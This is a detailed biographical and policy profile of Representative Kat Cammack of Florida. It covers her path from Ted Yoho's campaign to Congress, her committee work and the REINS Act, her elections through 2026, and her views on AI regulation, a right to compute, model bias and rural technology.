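# Kat Cammack: from congressional staffer to Republican Representative for Florida

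## From Ted Yoho's campaign to the 2020 election

Kat Cammack, a Republican, has represented Florida's 3rd congressional district in the United States House of Representatives since January 3, 2021. She previously worked for her predecessor, Ted Yoho, first as campaign manager and then on his congressional staff. Cammack sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most bills on telecommunications and consumer protection and a good deal of technology policy. She also chairs the Republican Study Committee's task force on artificial intelligence, blockchain, biotechnology and similar fields, according to the committee's *Emerging Technology Task Force* page. The Republican Study Committee (RSC) is the largest caucus of conservative House Republicans; it develops policy but has no formal power over bills. Cammack won a fourth term in November 2026, and her office announced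 days later that Florida's House Republicans had chosen her to chair their delegation.

Little in Cammack's early career suggested a focus on technology. She worked on campaigns and ran a congressman's office before being elected to Congress in a district where she had lived for less than a decade.

### The district

The 3rd district covers twelve counties in North Central Florida. Its largest city is Gainesville, home of the University of Florida. Farms, ranches and small towns surround the city, but about 71 percent of the district's residents live in areas classified as urban. The Cook Partisan Voting Index, which compares a district's recent presidential votes with the nation's, rates it R+10, or ten points more Republican than the country.

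The district's map was different in 2020, when it covered Alachua (which contains Gainesville), Bradford, Clay, Putnam and Union counties and most of Marion. Its Cook rating was R+9, and Donald Trump had beaten Hillary Clinton there by 56 percent to 40 in 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida's 3rd Congressional District election, 2020 (August 18 Republican primary)*. No Democrat had come close to winning since 2010, so the Republican nominee could expect to win the seat.

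### Education and the 2012 campaign

Cammack grew up outside Denver and studied at what is now Metropolitan State University of Denver, where she held the student seat on the board of trustees. In 2009 she interned for Representative Mike Coffman, a Colorado Republican.

Sources differ on the year of Cammack's first degree. The U.S. House of Representatives' official biography, *CAMMACK, Kat*, gives 2011, while Ballotpedia's *Kat Cammack* and the *Kat Cammack* profile from Iowa State University's Catt Center give 2015. According to MSU Denver's alumni article *Kat Cammack was once homeless*, the university let her take part in the 2011 commencement although she had not finished her senior honors thesis, and she returned in 2015 to complete the degree, planning to attend graduate school. She earned a master's degree in national defense and strategic studies from the Naval War College in 2018.

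Cammack traces her move into politics to 2011, when her family lost its cattle ranch. In Townhall's *From Cattle Ranch to Congress* (2020), an opinion column, she blamed the Home Affordable Modification Program, a 2009 federal program that paid lenders to ease the mortgages of struggling borrowers. WUFT's *Kat Cammack Wins Florida’s 3rd Congressional District To Succeed Ted Yoho* (2020) reported that Adam Christensen, her Democratic opponent in 2020, responded with records of repeated additional loans on the property, which he said was not a functioning ranch. The loans help explain the debt, but they do not settle how the program treated the family.

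A family friend put Cammack in touch with Yoho, and by her own account she drove to Florida in September 2011 to join his campaign. She became its manager at 24, with no Washington experience beyond an internship. Yoho was a large-animal veterinarian who had never held office. In a four-way primary, he faced Cliff Stearns, a twelve-term congressman who outspent him by more than four to one and still had $2 million in the bank at the end.

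Stearns had weaknesses, though, and The Hill's *Yoho takes unorthodox path to Hill* describes how the campaign used them. New district lines had cut Stearns off from his base in Ocala, and he seldom appeared in the rural counties, which Yoho toured. The campaign bought a single television ad, in which actors in suits, playing career politicians, slung mud and fed at a trough with pigs. Yoho won the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes and the general election by close to two to one. It is hard to say how much Cammack contributed as campaign manager, since the new map and Stearns's absence explain a good part of the result. But the race gave her a winning campaign in the same counties where she would later run.

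### The years on Yoho's staff

Cammack joined Yoho's congressional office in January 2013. She has generally described her position as deputy chief of staff. Each member decides what that job involves. Corey Capman, who held the title under Representative Warren Davidson, ran day-to-day operations for both the Washington and district offices, according to the USDA staff biography *Corey Capman*. That suggests a job closer to management than to drafting bills.

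Cammack's account of her work as an aide emphasizes the district. In a 2020 Ballotpedia survey, she said she had "spearheaded the funding and building of four new VA clinics" in the district and worked to protect gun rights. Her Republican Study Committee biography adds advocacy for small businesses, military families and agricultural producers. These are a politician's descriptions of her own record. New clinics need money from Congress and decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), so her share in them was probably smaller than "spearheaded" implies. It is more plausible that the job taught her casework, which means helping constituents deal with federal agencies. She named casework in the same survey as one of a representative's important duties.

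National Review's *Making Noise in the House* (2013) counted a chief of staff who had started at 24 among Yoho's "unorthodox staffing decisions." Reporters later checked congressional employment records and found that Cammack was chief of staff throughout 2013, then a part-time employee for more than five years, then deputy chief of staff from August 2019 to the end of that year, according to WUFT's *Yoho’s Former Aide Wins Republican Primary In Florida’s 3rd Congressional District* (2020).

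In June 2020, Yoho gave his own version of Cammack's 2013 job change in a Facebook post, which Jennifer Cabrera reproduced in *Tyler Yoho supports Gavin Rollins*. He wrote that Cammack's move from chief of staff in Washington to deputy chief of staff in the district was a demotion, "for reasons not to be disclosed." He added that she had then worked for the office "in a satisfactory manner" until she decided to run for Congress. The post later disappeared from his campaign's account, and Yoho would not discuss the matter further.

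These accounts fit together fairly well. Cammack was chief of staff in 2013, so MSU Denver is wrong that she started as deputy. The Catt Center is also wrong that she remained chief of staff until 2019. After 2013 she worked as deputy chief of staff, according to both Yoho and Cammack, regardless of her payroll title. The reason for the change remains unknown, and an unexplained remark made during a primary is weak evidence for any explanation.

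Part-time status is consistent with Cammack's other work. She owned a political consulting firm, Grit Strategies, which charged Yoho's campaign $130,160 over two election cycles. The congressional office paid her $101,977 in 2019.

The House biography lists Cammack on Yoho's staff from 2012 to 2020, while the Catt Center gives 2013 to 2019. Yoho had no congressional office before January 2013, so the 2012 date can only refer to the campaign. The difference in end dates seems to come from paperwork. LegiStorm's *Rep. Kat Cammack*, an entry in a database on Congress and its staff, lists a new-hire financial disclosure for 2013 and a termination disclosure for 2020, which would fit a departure at the very end of December 2019.

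### The 2020 race

In his first campaign, Yoho had promised to serve no more than four terms, a criticism of Stearns's long tenure. By 2019, many people in the district doubted he would keep the promise, because he had filed as a candidate for 2020 and was still raising money. Florida Politics' *Maybe running again, maybe not* reported one theory that Yoho's filing was a placeholder for Cammack and would give her a better chance in a crowded field.

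Yoho announced on December 10, 2019, that he would keep his pledge and not run again. He acknowledged that he could have argued his way out of it because the district had changed, but wrote that "a person's word is their bond." Cammack launched her campaign days later, with a steering committee of 120 community leaders and, she said, more than $100,000 in pledged contributions. Four other Republicans had already filed, according to WUFT's *Ted Yoho's Former Deputy Chief Of Staff Kat Cammack To Run*. Judson Sapp, a railroad contractor who had run against Yoho in the 2018 primary, was the early favorite.

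The open, safely Republican seat drew ten candidates onto the ballot for the Republican primary on August 18, 2020. Only registered Republicans could vote, and a plurality was enough to win because Florida holds no runoff.

| Candidate | Background | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kat Cammack | Former aide to Yoho | 21,679 | 25.2% |
| Judson Sapp | Railroad contractor | 17,180 | 20.0% |
| Gavin Rollins | Clay County commissioner | 13,118 | 15.3% |
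| James St. George | Physician | 12,125 | 14.1% |
| Todd Chase | Former Gainesville city commissioner | 8,165 | 9.5% |
| Five others | | 13,674 | 15.9% |

Cammack won with less money than her two best-funded rivals. She had raised about $490,000 before the primary, compared with $770,000 for Sapp and $920,000 for St. George, who each lent their campaigns at least $500,000. She also had less support from Florida's members of Congress. Sapp was endorsed by Matt Gaetz, John Rutherford and Vern Buchanan, the delegation chair whom Cammack is now set to succeed, and St. George was endorsed by Neal Dunn. Cammack's backers included Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky and two Tea Party organizations. The leading candidates differed little on policy and mostly competed over who was closest to Trump.

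Yoho endorsed no one in the primary, WUFT reported on the night of the vote. Florida Politics' *Kat Cammack wins Republican nomination in CD 3* likewise said he let the contest play out. MSU Denver's celebratory profile of Cammack, a graduate, says he endorsed her when he retired, but it appeared in January 2021, whereas the two Florida outlets covered the race as it happened. If Yoho's 2019 filing was really a favor to Cammack, he did little to follow it up. His son Tyler backed Rollins at a June fundraiser, where he questioned Cammack's integrity and said her frequent use of his father's name did not mean his father had endorsed her. Tyler's remarks prompted Yoho's post about the demotion.

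Cammack's connection to Yoho was still useful. Florida Politics judged that having the strongest link to him in the field likely helped her, and noted that her television ad recalled his 2012 ad with the pigs. Tea Party Express' *ELECTION ALERT* (2020) announced the group's endorsement of Cammack, which its chief strategist, Sal Russo, justified by citing her years working with Yoho. Rollins evidently saw value in the family name too, since he had Tyler Yoho co-chair a fundraiser.

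Seven years as an aide had evidently not made Cammack widely known to voters. A survey for Sapp's campaign, released in April, had her at 3 percent. In June, WPA Intelligence found her at 10 percent, two points behind Sapp, with 60 percent of voters undecided. By early August she led Sapp 25 percent to 15 in a Meer Research poll. Most of her support came over the summer, when she held frequent online chats on Facebook and ran broadcast ads. Cammack credits her early switch to digital campaigning during the pandemic. Most likely, her years on Yoho's staff gave her contacts and a claim on his supporters, and the summer campaign turned these into votes. The crowded field also helped, as she needed only about a quarter of the Republican vote to beat nine opponents.

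Trump had also stayed out of the primary. He endorsed Cammack in September, after she had won the nomination, and received her at the White House.

In the general election Cammack faced Christensen, a 27-year-old who ran an analytical laboratory and favored government-provided health care, free college education and a basic income. He said officials of his own party had called the race "unwinnable" for him. Cammack spent about $383,000 after the primary and Christensen nearly $100,000. On November 3 she won by 223,075 votes to 167,326, or 57.1 percent to 42.9. Christensen carried only Alachua County, by about 34,000 votes, while Cammack won suburban Clay County by 46,000. WUFT found that she had slightly outperformed Yoho's 2016 result in five of the six counties. Any Republican nominee could have expected roughly the same result there, so the August primary decided the seat.

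Cammack took office at 32, the youngest Republican woman in the House. During the campaign she had told Ballotpedia that her three priorities were illegal immigration, gun rights and opposition to abortion, and she mentioned technology there only as equipment for the border. After the election she told Townhall that she was working to get a seat on the Agriculture Committee, which she received. But when MSU Denver asked about her top priority as a legislator, she named broadband internet for rural and underserved areas, saying that commerce, schooling and health care had all come to depend on a reliable connection.

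## Committees and standing in the House Republican conference, 2021 to 2026

Cammack did not get a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most broadband bills, until her second term. Her first assignments, Agriculture and Homeland Security, better matched her campaign's focus on the district's farms and the border.

### Committee assignments

The U.S. House of Representatives lists her full committees as follows.

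| Congress | Years | Committees |
|---|---|---|
| 117th | 2021–2023 | Agriculture; Homeland Security; Select Committee on Economic Disparity and Fairness in Growth |
| 118th | 2023–2025 | Agriculture; Energy and Commerce |
| 119th | 2025–2027 | Agriculture; Energy and Commerce |

As a freshman, Cammack was already the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Homeland Security subcommittee on emergency preparedness, response and recovery. The select committee was a less important assignment because it could hold hearings and publish a report but could not send bills to the floor.

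Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, and Cammack left Homeland Security for Energy and Commerce, where she joined the Communications and Technology subcommittee. Members who join Energy and Commerce usually leave their other standing committees because of the workload, but Cammack kept Agriculture, which suggests she thought it too useful to her district to give up.

### What Energy and Commerce controls

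House rules give the committee jurisdiction over public health, most energy policy and interstate commerce in general, as well as telecommunications and consumer protection. Its energy jurisdiction includes the production and pricing of fuels, the reliability of the power grid, interstate electricity transmission and the civilian nuclear industry. It also oversees the agencies that regulate these fields, including the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Energy.

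Any member can introduce a bill on these subjects, but a committee seat also gives a member a say in the markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it on. Most bills never reach markup, because the chair decides which ones to take up. Cammack's App Store Freedom Act, a 2025 bill on Apple's and Google's control of phone apps, went to Energy and Commerce, so she could press its case with colleagues she worked with every week. The committee shares technology policy with the Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust and copyright, and the Science Committee, which handles much federal research.

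### The Agriculture seat

The House Agriculture Committee matters to the 3rd district because it handles the farm bill, the large periodic law that sets crop insurance, farm loans, conservation payments and food aid. The law also authorizes agricultural research, which matters to the University of Florida as a land-grant university. The committee approved the Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026 (H.R. 7567) on March 5, 2026, after a 25-hour markup, and the full House passed it on April 30, according to *Press Releases* from Kat Cammack's office. The office called House passage a landmark victory for Florida agriculture and said the bill contained her priorities.

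Disaster aid is the other recurring theme. In February 2026 Kat Cammack's office announced that Florida producers could apply for more than $600 million to cover losses from the 2023 and 2024 hurricanes. A week later she stood beside Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins as Rollins signed a disaster declaration for counties hit by a winter freeze. Neither announcement proves that Cammack obtained the aid, but her seat on the committee that oversees the Department of Agriculture gives her a better chance of being heard there.

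### With the leadership and against it

In her first major vote, on the night of January 6, 2021, Cammack joined 138 other House Republicans in voting to reject electoral votes from Arizona, Pennsylvania or both. A mob had stormed the Capitol earlier that day, and she told the House that the attack had only strengthened her objection. The 139 Republicans made up about two-thirds of the conference and included its two top leaders, Kevin McCarthy and Steve Scalise. Numerous inquiries have since found no evidence of fraud or unfairness large enough to change the election's outcome.

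During her first term, Cammack ran to chair the Republican Study Committee (RSC) in the Congress beginning in 2023, but withdrew and endorsed Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, who won. The bid did little harm to her standing, and in 2025 the RSC put her in charge of its task force on emerging technology.

Cammack became more visible during McCarthy's struggle to become Speaker in January 2023. About 20 Republicans refused to support him, and on the second day of voting they backed Byron Donalds, another Floridian. Cammack gave one of that day's speeches nominating McCarthy. It drew notice mainly because she claimed, without offering evidence, that there were "popcorn and blankets and alcohol" on the Democratic side of the chamber. McCarthy won on the 15th ballot, and Cammack was not among the eight Republicans who voted to remove him that October.

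Cammack was loyal to McCarthy but voted against his biggest deal. In May 2023 he agreed with President Joe Biden to suspend the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, until January 2025 in return for limits on spending. The House passed the resulting Fiscal Responsibility Act by 314 votes to 117, with 149 Republicans in favor and 71, including Cammack, against. She had supported an earlier Republican version that contained her own bill on federal regulations. The final deal left that bill out, which may partly explain her vote, though many conservatives objected to the spending levels alone.

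Cammack also broke with most of her party on war. In June 2021 she was one of 49 House Republicans who voted to repeal the 2002 Iraq war authorization, and in 2023 she was one of 47 who voted to direct Biden to withdraw American troops from Syria. But she supported some involvement abroad, voting in 2022 for the law that made it easier to lend weapons to Ukraine.

On July 19, 2022, Cammack and 46 other House Republicans voted for the Respect for Marriage Act, a bill to repeal the Defense of Marriage Act and protect federal recognition of same-sex marriages. McCarthy and Scalise voted no. Cammack wrote that under the Fourteenth Amendment the law could not treat one group of citizens differently from another. The Senate then added protections for religious organizations, and in December Cammack voted against the amended bill, which became law. She had earlier voted against the Equality Act,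 which would have banned discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity in employment, housing and other areas.

These votes suggest that Cammack is a conservative who supports party leaders in leadership contests but is willing to oppose them on spending and war. This is a fairly comfortable position because it keeps her on good terms with the people who assign committee seats without making her answerable for every compromise they make.

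In March 2025 Cammack and Senator Katie Britt of Alabama announced the Republican Women's Caucus at the White House. It brings together women from both chambers to coordinate on legislation and gain a larger role in the party. An earlier group for Republican women in the House lapsed after its chair, Renee Ellmers, lost a primary in 2016. By April 2026 the new caucus had 28 representatives, ten senators and two non-voting delegates. It gives Cammack a following outside Florida and regular dealings with senators.

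### The REINS Act

The bill most closely associated with Cammack before her work on technology is the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act, or REINS Act. House Republicans had passed versions of it before she was elected, in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017, and Senator Rand Paul, who endorsed her in 2020, has long sponsored it in the Senate.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies already send their finished rules to Congress, which can pass a resolution to cancel one. The president can veto that resolution, and usually would if the rule came from his own administration. If Congress does nothing, the rule stands. The REINS Act reverses this default for the costliest rules:

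1. The head of the White House office that reviews regulations decides whether a rule is "major." It is major if it will probably affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, cause a major increase in costs or prices, or do significant harm to competition, employment, investment, productivity, innovation or the ability of American companies to compete abroad.
2. Leaders in both chambers introduce a joint resolution approving the rule. Members cannot amend it, and senators cannot filibuster it.
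3. Both chambers must pass the resolution within 70 of their working days, and the president must sign it like any other law.
4. If they miss the deadline, the rule does not take effect, and Congress cannot take it up again under the fast procedure until after the next election.

The president could put a major rule into force for one 90-day period in an emergency, or for reasons such as national security or criminal law enforcement. Monetary policy would be exempt. Smaller rules would take effect as they do now, unless Congress voted to cancel them.

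Cammack's first version of the REINS Act, H.R. 1776, did not advance in the Democratic House of 2021–2022. Her second, H.R. 277, was due for a House vote in June 2023, but eleven hard-line conservatives, angry with McCarthy over the debt-limit deal, blocked the procedural vote needed to bring up the bill and several other Republican measures. After the leadership came to terms with them, the House passed H.R. 277 on June 14 by 221 votes to 210. The Democratic Senate did not take it up. Cammack reintroduced the bill in January 2025 as H.R. 142. Republicans by then held both chambers and the presidency, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the party had 53 seats. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee wrote a form of the proposal into that year's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the final law omitted it. H.R. 142 will lapse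 with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law before then.

Supporters argue that the REINS Act would make Congress more accountable by requiring every member to take a position on every costly rule. Congress often passes broad statutes and leaves agencies to settle the expensive details, so a voter who dislikes a rule has nobody to vote out except the president. The existing check is also weak, because Congress had used the 1996 law to cancel only one rule before 2017.

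Critics reply that needed rules would stall. Agencies issue dozens of major rules in an ordinary year, and either chamber could block one by failing to vote on it. The $100 million test also covers routine rules, such as those that set Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors each year. Because the test isn't limited to costs, it could also delay the rules of an administration trying to loosen regulation.

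The critics have a stronger case against the default, which treats delay as rejection. Congress regularly misses its own deadlines for funding the government, so this default would give a great deal of power to anyone who prefers delay. But the complaint that members of Congress escape blame for rules their laws made possible remains unanswered. A narrower bill, with a higher threshold and an exception for routine payments, would address some of the criticism and keep the votes that supporters want.

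### Elections after 2020

New district lines took effect with the 2022 election. The 3rd district lost suburban Clay County and gained several rural counties to the north and west, so Cammack's later results are not directly comparable with her first. In the 2022 primary she beat Justin Waters by 84.8 percent to 15.2 percent.

| Year | Cammack | Democratic opponent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 178,101 (62.5%) | Danielle Hawk, 103,382 (36.3%) | 26.2 points |
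| 2024 | 241,174 (61.6%) | Tom Wells, 150,283 (38.4%) | 23.2 points |
| 2026 | 165,666 (55.1%) | Seth Harp, 129,172 (43.0%) | 12.1 points |

Florida changed its congressional map again in May 2026, redrawing 21 of the state's 28 districts but leaving Districts 1 through 7, including Cammack's, unchanged (Jacksonville Today, *Breaking down the changes in Florida's new congressional districts*, 2026). In *Redistricting*, a memo from the state's elections office, Reeve (2026) told candidates that the map applied to that year's races. Analysts expected the map to give Republicans 24 seats, but the party won 20, the same number as in 2024.

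Seth Harp had secured his place on the November ballot by the night of the August primaries, when Sarabia (2026) reported the matchup in *Seth Harp to challenge Kat Cammack for Florida's 3rd Congressional District*. The general election was not close, and Montalto (2026), in *Kat Cammack wins reelection, AP projects*, reported Cammack's win less than two hours after the district's polls closed on November 3. Still, her margin was about half that of 2024. The district's lines had not changed, so the most likely cause is the national swing against Republicans. Her share of the vote fell by 6.5 points, slightly less than the 7.4 points that Republican House candidates lost across Florida, although the statewide figure is only a rough guide because other districts were redrawn.

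Cammack's fourth term also raises the issue of term limits, an old one in this district. In March 2020 she signed a pledge to support a constitutional amendment limiting House members to three terms. Unlike Yoho's promise, the pledge did not commit her to leave office voluntarily.

### Entering the minority

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. They had won at least 258 of its 435 seats by November 22, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), leaving Republicans with at most 177. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina and Lauren Boebert of Colorado, both members of the Republican Women's Caucus, were among the Republicans who lost.

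On November 10, House Republicans chose Jim Jordan of Ohio over Scalise as their new leader by 106 votes to 73 (Freking, 2026, *Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio elected to lead House Republicans*). Jordan co-founded the House Freedom Caucus, the hard-line conservative group that had made much of McCarthy's speakership miserable. Rahman (2026), in *The GOP's right wing is entering a new era*, noted that some of the most conservative members had backed Jordan, arguing that the party needed a new direction after its defeat. The ballot was secret, so the count does not show how Cammack voted.

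Political Wire's *House GOP Gears Up for Leadership Reshuffling* (2026) does not name Cammack among the candidates for leader, whip or conference chair, but it does name another Floridian, Greg Steube, as a challenger for conference chair. Cammack did win the chair of Florida's Republican delegation, a post with no formal authority over legislation. The post may matter more than before because the state's 20 Republicans will make up more than a ninth of their shrunken conference. On Energy and Commerce, a Democratic chair will now decide which bills get a markup, and Cammack's bills will need Democratic support to move.

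## Artificial intelligence task forces and stated views, 2024 to 2026

Cammack's formal work on artificial intelligence (AI) began in February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson appointed her to the House AI Task Force, a new bipartisan group created to recommend how Congress should approach the technology. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, chose twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired the group, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, lists four Floridians among the twelve Republicans: Cammack, Neal Dunn, Scott Franklin and Laurel Lee.

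In her statement on joining the task force, quoted in Alachua Chronicle's *Congresswoman Kat Cammack appointed to new House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, Cammack said Congress needed to know "the capabilities and dangers of this emerging technology." She hoped to protect constitutional freedoms and national security "without stifling innovation." She did not specify the dangers in the statement.

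### The House AI Task Force

The task force's job was to write a report, and it could not amend or approve bills. It met 25 times in 2024, according to the Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025). Its members consulted more than 100 experts from companies, universities, government and civil society. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries received the finished report on December 17, the day Jeffries's office announced its delivery in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

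The report made 89 recommendations on subjects from copyright to farming. It favored moving in small steps and leaving most oversight to the agencies that already regulate each industry, rather than to a single new AI regulator.

The task force took no side on whether federal AI law should preempt, or override, state law. Its report explained that Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further, or set a ceiling that states could not exceed. Congress could also preempt state law on some AI questions and not others. The task force's only recommendation on preemption was to study the federal and state rules that already applied to AI. An evenly divided group probably could not have agreed on much more, but this left the hardest choice to the next Congress.

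The task force was more definite in its energy chapter, concluding that American leadership in AI depended on a strong power grid and that the growth of data centers was already straining the existing one. It recommended research into more efficient chips and new energy technology, and better tracking of how much electricity data centers use. It also said that the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost, which matters in the later dispute over data centers.

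In April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many of them based on the report, into the American Leadership in AI Act. The bill includes provisions on voluntary testing standards, shared research computing and penalties for AI-enabled fraud. Lieu's office did not list preemption among its aims.

Cammack's own part in the report is hard to trace because the 24 members issued it jointly. The best record of her priorities at the time is an interview in FedScoop's *Election integrity and ‘digital liberty’ are top of mind for House AI*. She joked that colleagues treated her office as "effectively House IT" and brought in their iPhones for help. Her most urgent concern was the 2024 election, which she expected to be the country's first close encounter "with AI in a bad way." She mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and noted how easily people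 can remove the watermarks that identify AI-made material.

Cammack wanted the Federal Election Commission to set limits where it had the authority and Congress to fill the gaps. "This is not a situation where we want them to stand down," she told FedScoop. Her position was unusual for the House sponsor of the REINS Act, which would require congressional approval of costly regulations, although a rule on campaign ads would probably fall well below the bill's cost threshold. In September 2024 the commission did less than she had asked. It decided against a new rule and said that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking in another candidate's name applied with or without AI.

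### The RSC Emerging Technology Task Force

Cammack became the leader of the RSC's Emerging Technology Task Force when it launched in April 2025. Bakich (2025), in *Cammack Announces Launching of Task Force to Harness Emerging Modern Tech*, reported that the RSC's chair, August Pfluger of Texas, had appointed her, with Obernolte as vice chair. The task force's subjects include AI, biotechnology, robotics, quantum computing, wireless spectrum and blockchain, a kind of shared digital record that is difficult to alter.

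A month before the launch, Cammack and Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, introduced a bill to make the commerce secretary the president's main adviser on blockchain and to create a federal program to encourage its use.

Pfluger promised that the task force would put forward "bold proposals" and comprehensive legislation. But like the RSC, the task force cannot advance bills, so one of its members would have to introduce any proposal as a bill in the House. Its influence depends on persuading other Republicans. Most House Republicans belong to the RSC, so a proposal the RSC backed would start with a large bloc of likely votes.

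The Republican Study Committee's page for the task force carries Cammack's biography but lists no reports or events. The group may still have been active, since caucuses do much of their work in private briefings. Cammack has described its first job as teaching lawmakers and their staffs about technologies from AI to nanotechnology. Anyone without a basic understanding of a technology, she said, has "really no business trying to regulate it." Teaching leaves little public trace, but the comprehensive legislation that Pfluger promised would be public, and the page lists no bills.

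### A national standard and a right to compute

Cammack gave a fuller account of her views in a 2025 interview on the "Regulating AI" podcast, which The American Bazaar quoted at length. She objected to the growing patchwork of state AI laws and argued that because AI is both global and interstate commerce, Congress has an obligation "to establish a national standard." Her position went further than the House AI Task Force report she had helped produce, which treated federal preemption of state laws as an open question.

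The argument is clearly strong for a company that sells the same software in every state, because different definitions and reporting duties would make it repeat the same legal work many times. States reply that they acted because Congress had not, and that a weak national standard would remove existing protections. Which side is right depends on what the standard requires, which Cammack did not specify in the published quotations.

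Other Republicans have since taken the idea further. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a national AI framework for Congress to turn into law, and Johnson supported it (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte presented his own discussion draft as the start of a national conversation.

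Cammack also suggested a "national right to compute law," which she said would give people "enough flexibility" to compete. Pluribus News' *Right to Compute Bills Push Back on AI Regulation* traced the idea to a Montana bill and a proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution, both part of a libertarian reaction against AI regulation. Montana enacted its bill in 2025. Keith Ammon, the New Hampshire sponsor, compared the right to compute to freedom of the press and the right to bear arms.

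The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, offers one called the *Right to Compute Act*. It would require any government restriction on the lawful use of computing to be "narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary to fulfill a compelling government interest." The protection covers hardware and software, including machine learning and cryptography.

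That wording closely follows the test that American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights. Normally, a business challenging an economic regulation has to show that the regulation has no rational basis, and it nearly always loses. Under a right to compute, the government would have to prove that it had a compelling reason for the restriction and that a narrower restriction would not be enough. A ban on using AI for fraud would survive easily, because fraud is not a lawful use. A licensing requirement for everyone who trains a large model would be much harder to defend.

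Supporters see this as continuing an old freedom. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* compares computing power with the printing press and the personal computer, which people could generally use without the state's permission. The comparison falls short because a printing press cannot act on its own or find flaws in other people's computer systems. A court could still treat preventing serious harm as a compelling interest, but the government might have to produce strong evidence before any harm had occurred.

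A federal right to compute would raise problems that the state versions do not. Congress could use it to override state restrictions, but if it were an ordinary statute, a later Congress could repeal it or write exceptions into the next AI law. It might also become the national standard by default, removing many state rules without requiring developers to do anything in their place. Cammack's brief remarks do not show whether she wants that or would pair the right with federal safeguards.

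### Does regulation protect the largest companies?

Cammack argued on economic grounds that extreme regulation would raise the cost of entering the market. She said companies such as OpenAI and Google could afford to comply, so the rules would end up "protecting the space for them" while startups struggled.

Regulation can favor large companies because compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers and audits, that they can spread over far more revenue. After the European Union's main privacy law took effect in 2018, websites dropped many of their outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of the remaining business grew. Differing state laws make the problem worse because a small company may have to pay some of the fixed costs again in every state.

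Legislators can exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models places its strictest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cammack's App Store Freedom Act similarly covers only app stores with more than 100 million American users. She evidently accepts that a law can target large companies without seriously harming their smaller rivals.

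Exemptions only partly relieve small companies. A startup that builds on a large company's model may still pay for that company's compliance through higher prices, and a growing business may hesitate to expand past the exemption threshold. Many state laws also regulate the use of AI in areas such as hiring, where legislators are less willing to exempt small companies because they can harm an applicant as much as large ones can.

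On balance, Cammack's argument works better against broad rules on everyday uses of AI than against safety rules for the most capable models. Training one of those models already costs far more than most startups could raise, so testing requirements would add little to the barrier. The large companies' lobbying also fits poorly with her account. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which they would be unlikely to do if they valued those laws as protection from competitors.

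A right to compute would do little about the other advantages of large companies, because it restrains governments and would not help a startup afford enough chips.

### Bias in language models

Since 2024, Cammack has consistently complained that language models treat conservatives less favorably than Democrats. She told FedScoop that ChatGPT would write a poem about Nancy Pelosi but not one about Donald Trump, and that it described conservatives harshly and Democrats in glowing terms. She wanted developers to start from values such as free expression and diversity of thought, and described the choice as "digital liberty versus digital authoritarianism."

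On the podcast, Cammack gave the example of Google's Gemini, whose launch she called "one of the most disastrous rollouts we've seen." In February 2024, Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. The episode supports Cammack's point that developers' choices can distort what a model produces. It is weaker evidence of a deliberate political plan, since the results embarrassed Google.

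Several studies found that early versions of ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers, although the results varied with the wording of the questions. Cammack said on the podcast that there was extreme bias "on both sides" and that developers had to find a "sweet spot."

She also spoke of "consequences for models that have deliberate bias or a predetermined outcome." The shortened quotation leaves it unclear whether she meant penalties. If she did, an official would have to decide which answers were biased, which would be hard to reconcile with her fear of a "heavy hand" and with the First Amendment. President Trump took a narrower approach in July 2025, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. His order limits what the government buys and leaves other users free to choose.

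### Energy, farming and rural health care

Cammack told the podcast that AI needs an enormous amount of energy and that "you're not going to do it off of solar and wind." She called for a broad mix of energy sources and linked the power supply to domestic chip manufacturing, praising Nvidia's rapid progress. She is right that wind and solar cannot supply data centers, which run day and night, without storage or backup. But solar panels and batteries made up about four-fifths of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2025, and they are usually quicker to build than gas or nuclear plants. A policy that used every source would rely heavily on solar and batteries in the next few years.

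Cammack credited Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with helping to bring "over five trillion dollars" of announced private investment. That figure resembles White House tallies from the same period, which counted pledges across the whole economy. Some of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, so the total is weak evidence of the repeal's effect.

Cammack was more concrete about farming, a large part of her district's economy. She described "see and spray" equipment, in which cameras on a moving sprayer photograph the ground, software distinguishes weeds from crops, and only the nozzles above the weeds open. She said such systems assess each plant "in milliseconds," help farmers use water, herbicide and fertilizer more precisely, and should eventually benefit consumers. She also mentioned robots that pick specialty crops, which still require much hand labor.

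The House AI Task Force's report found that unreliable rural internet connections were slowing the use of AI on farms. Cammack had named broadband access as her top legislative priority after her first election.

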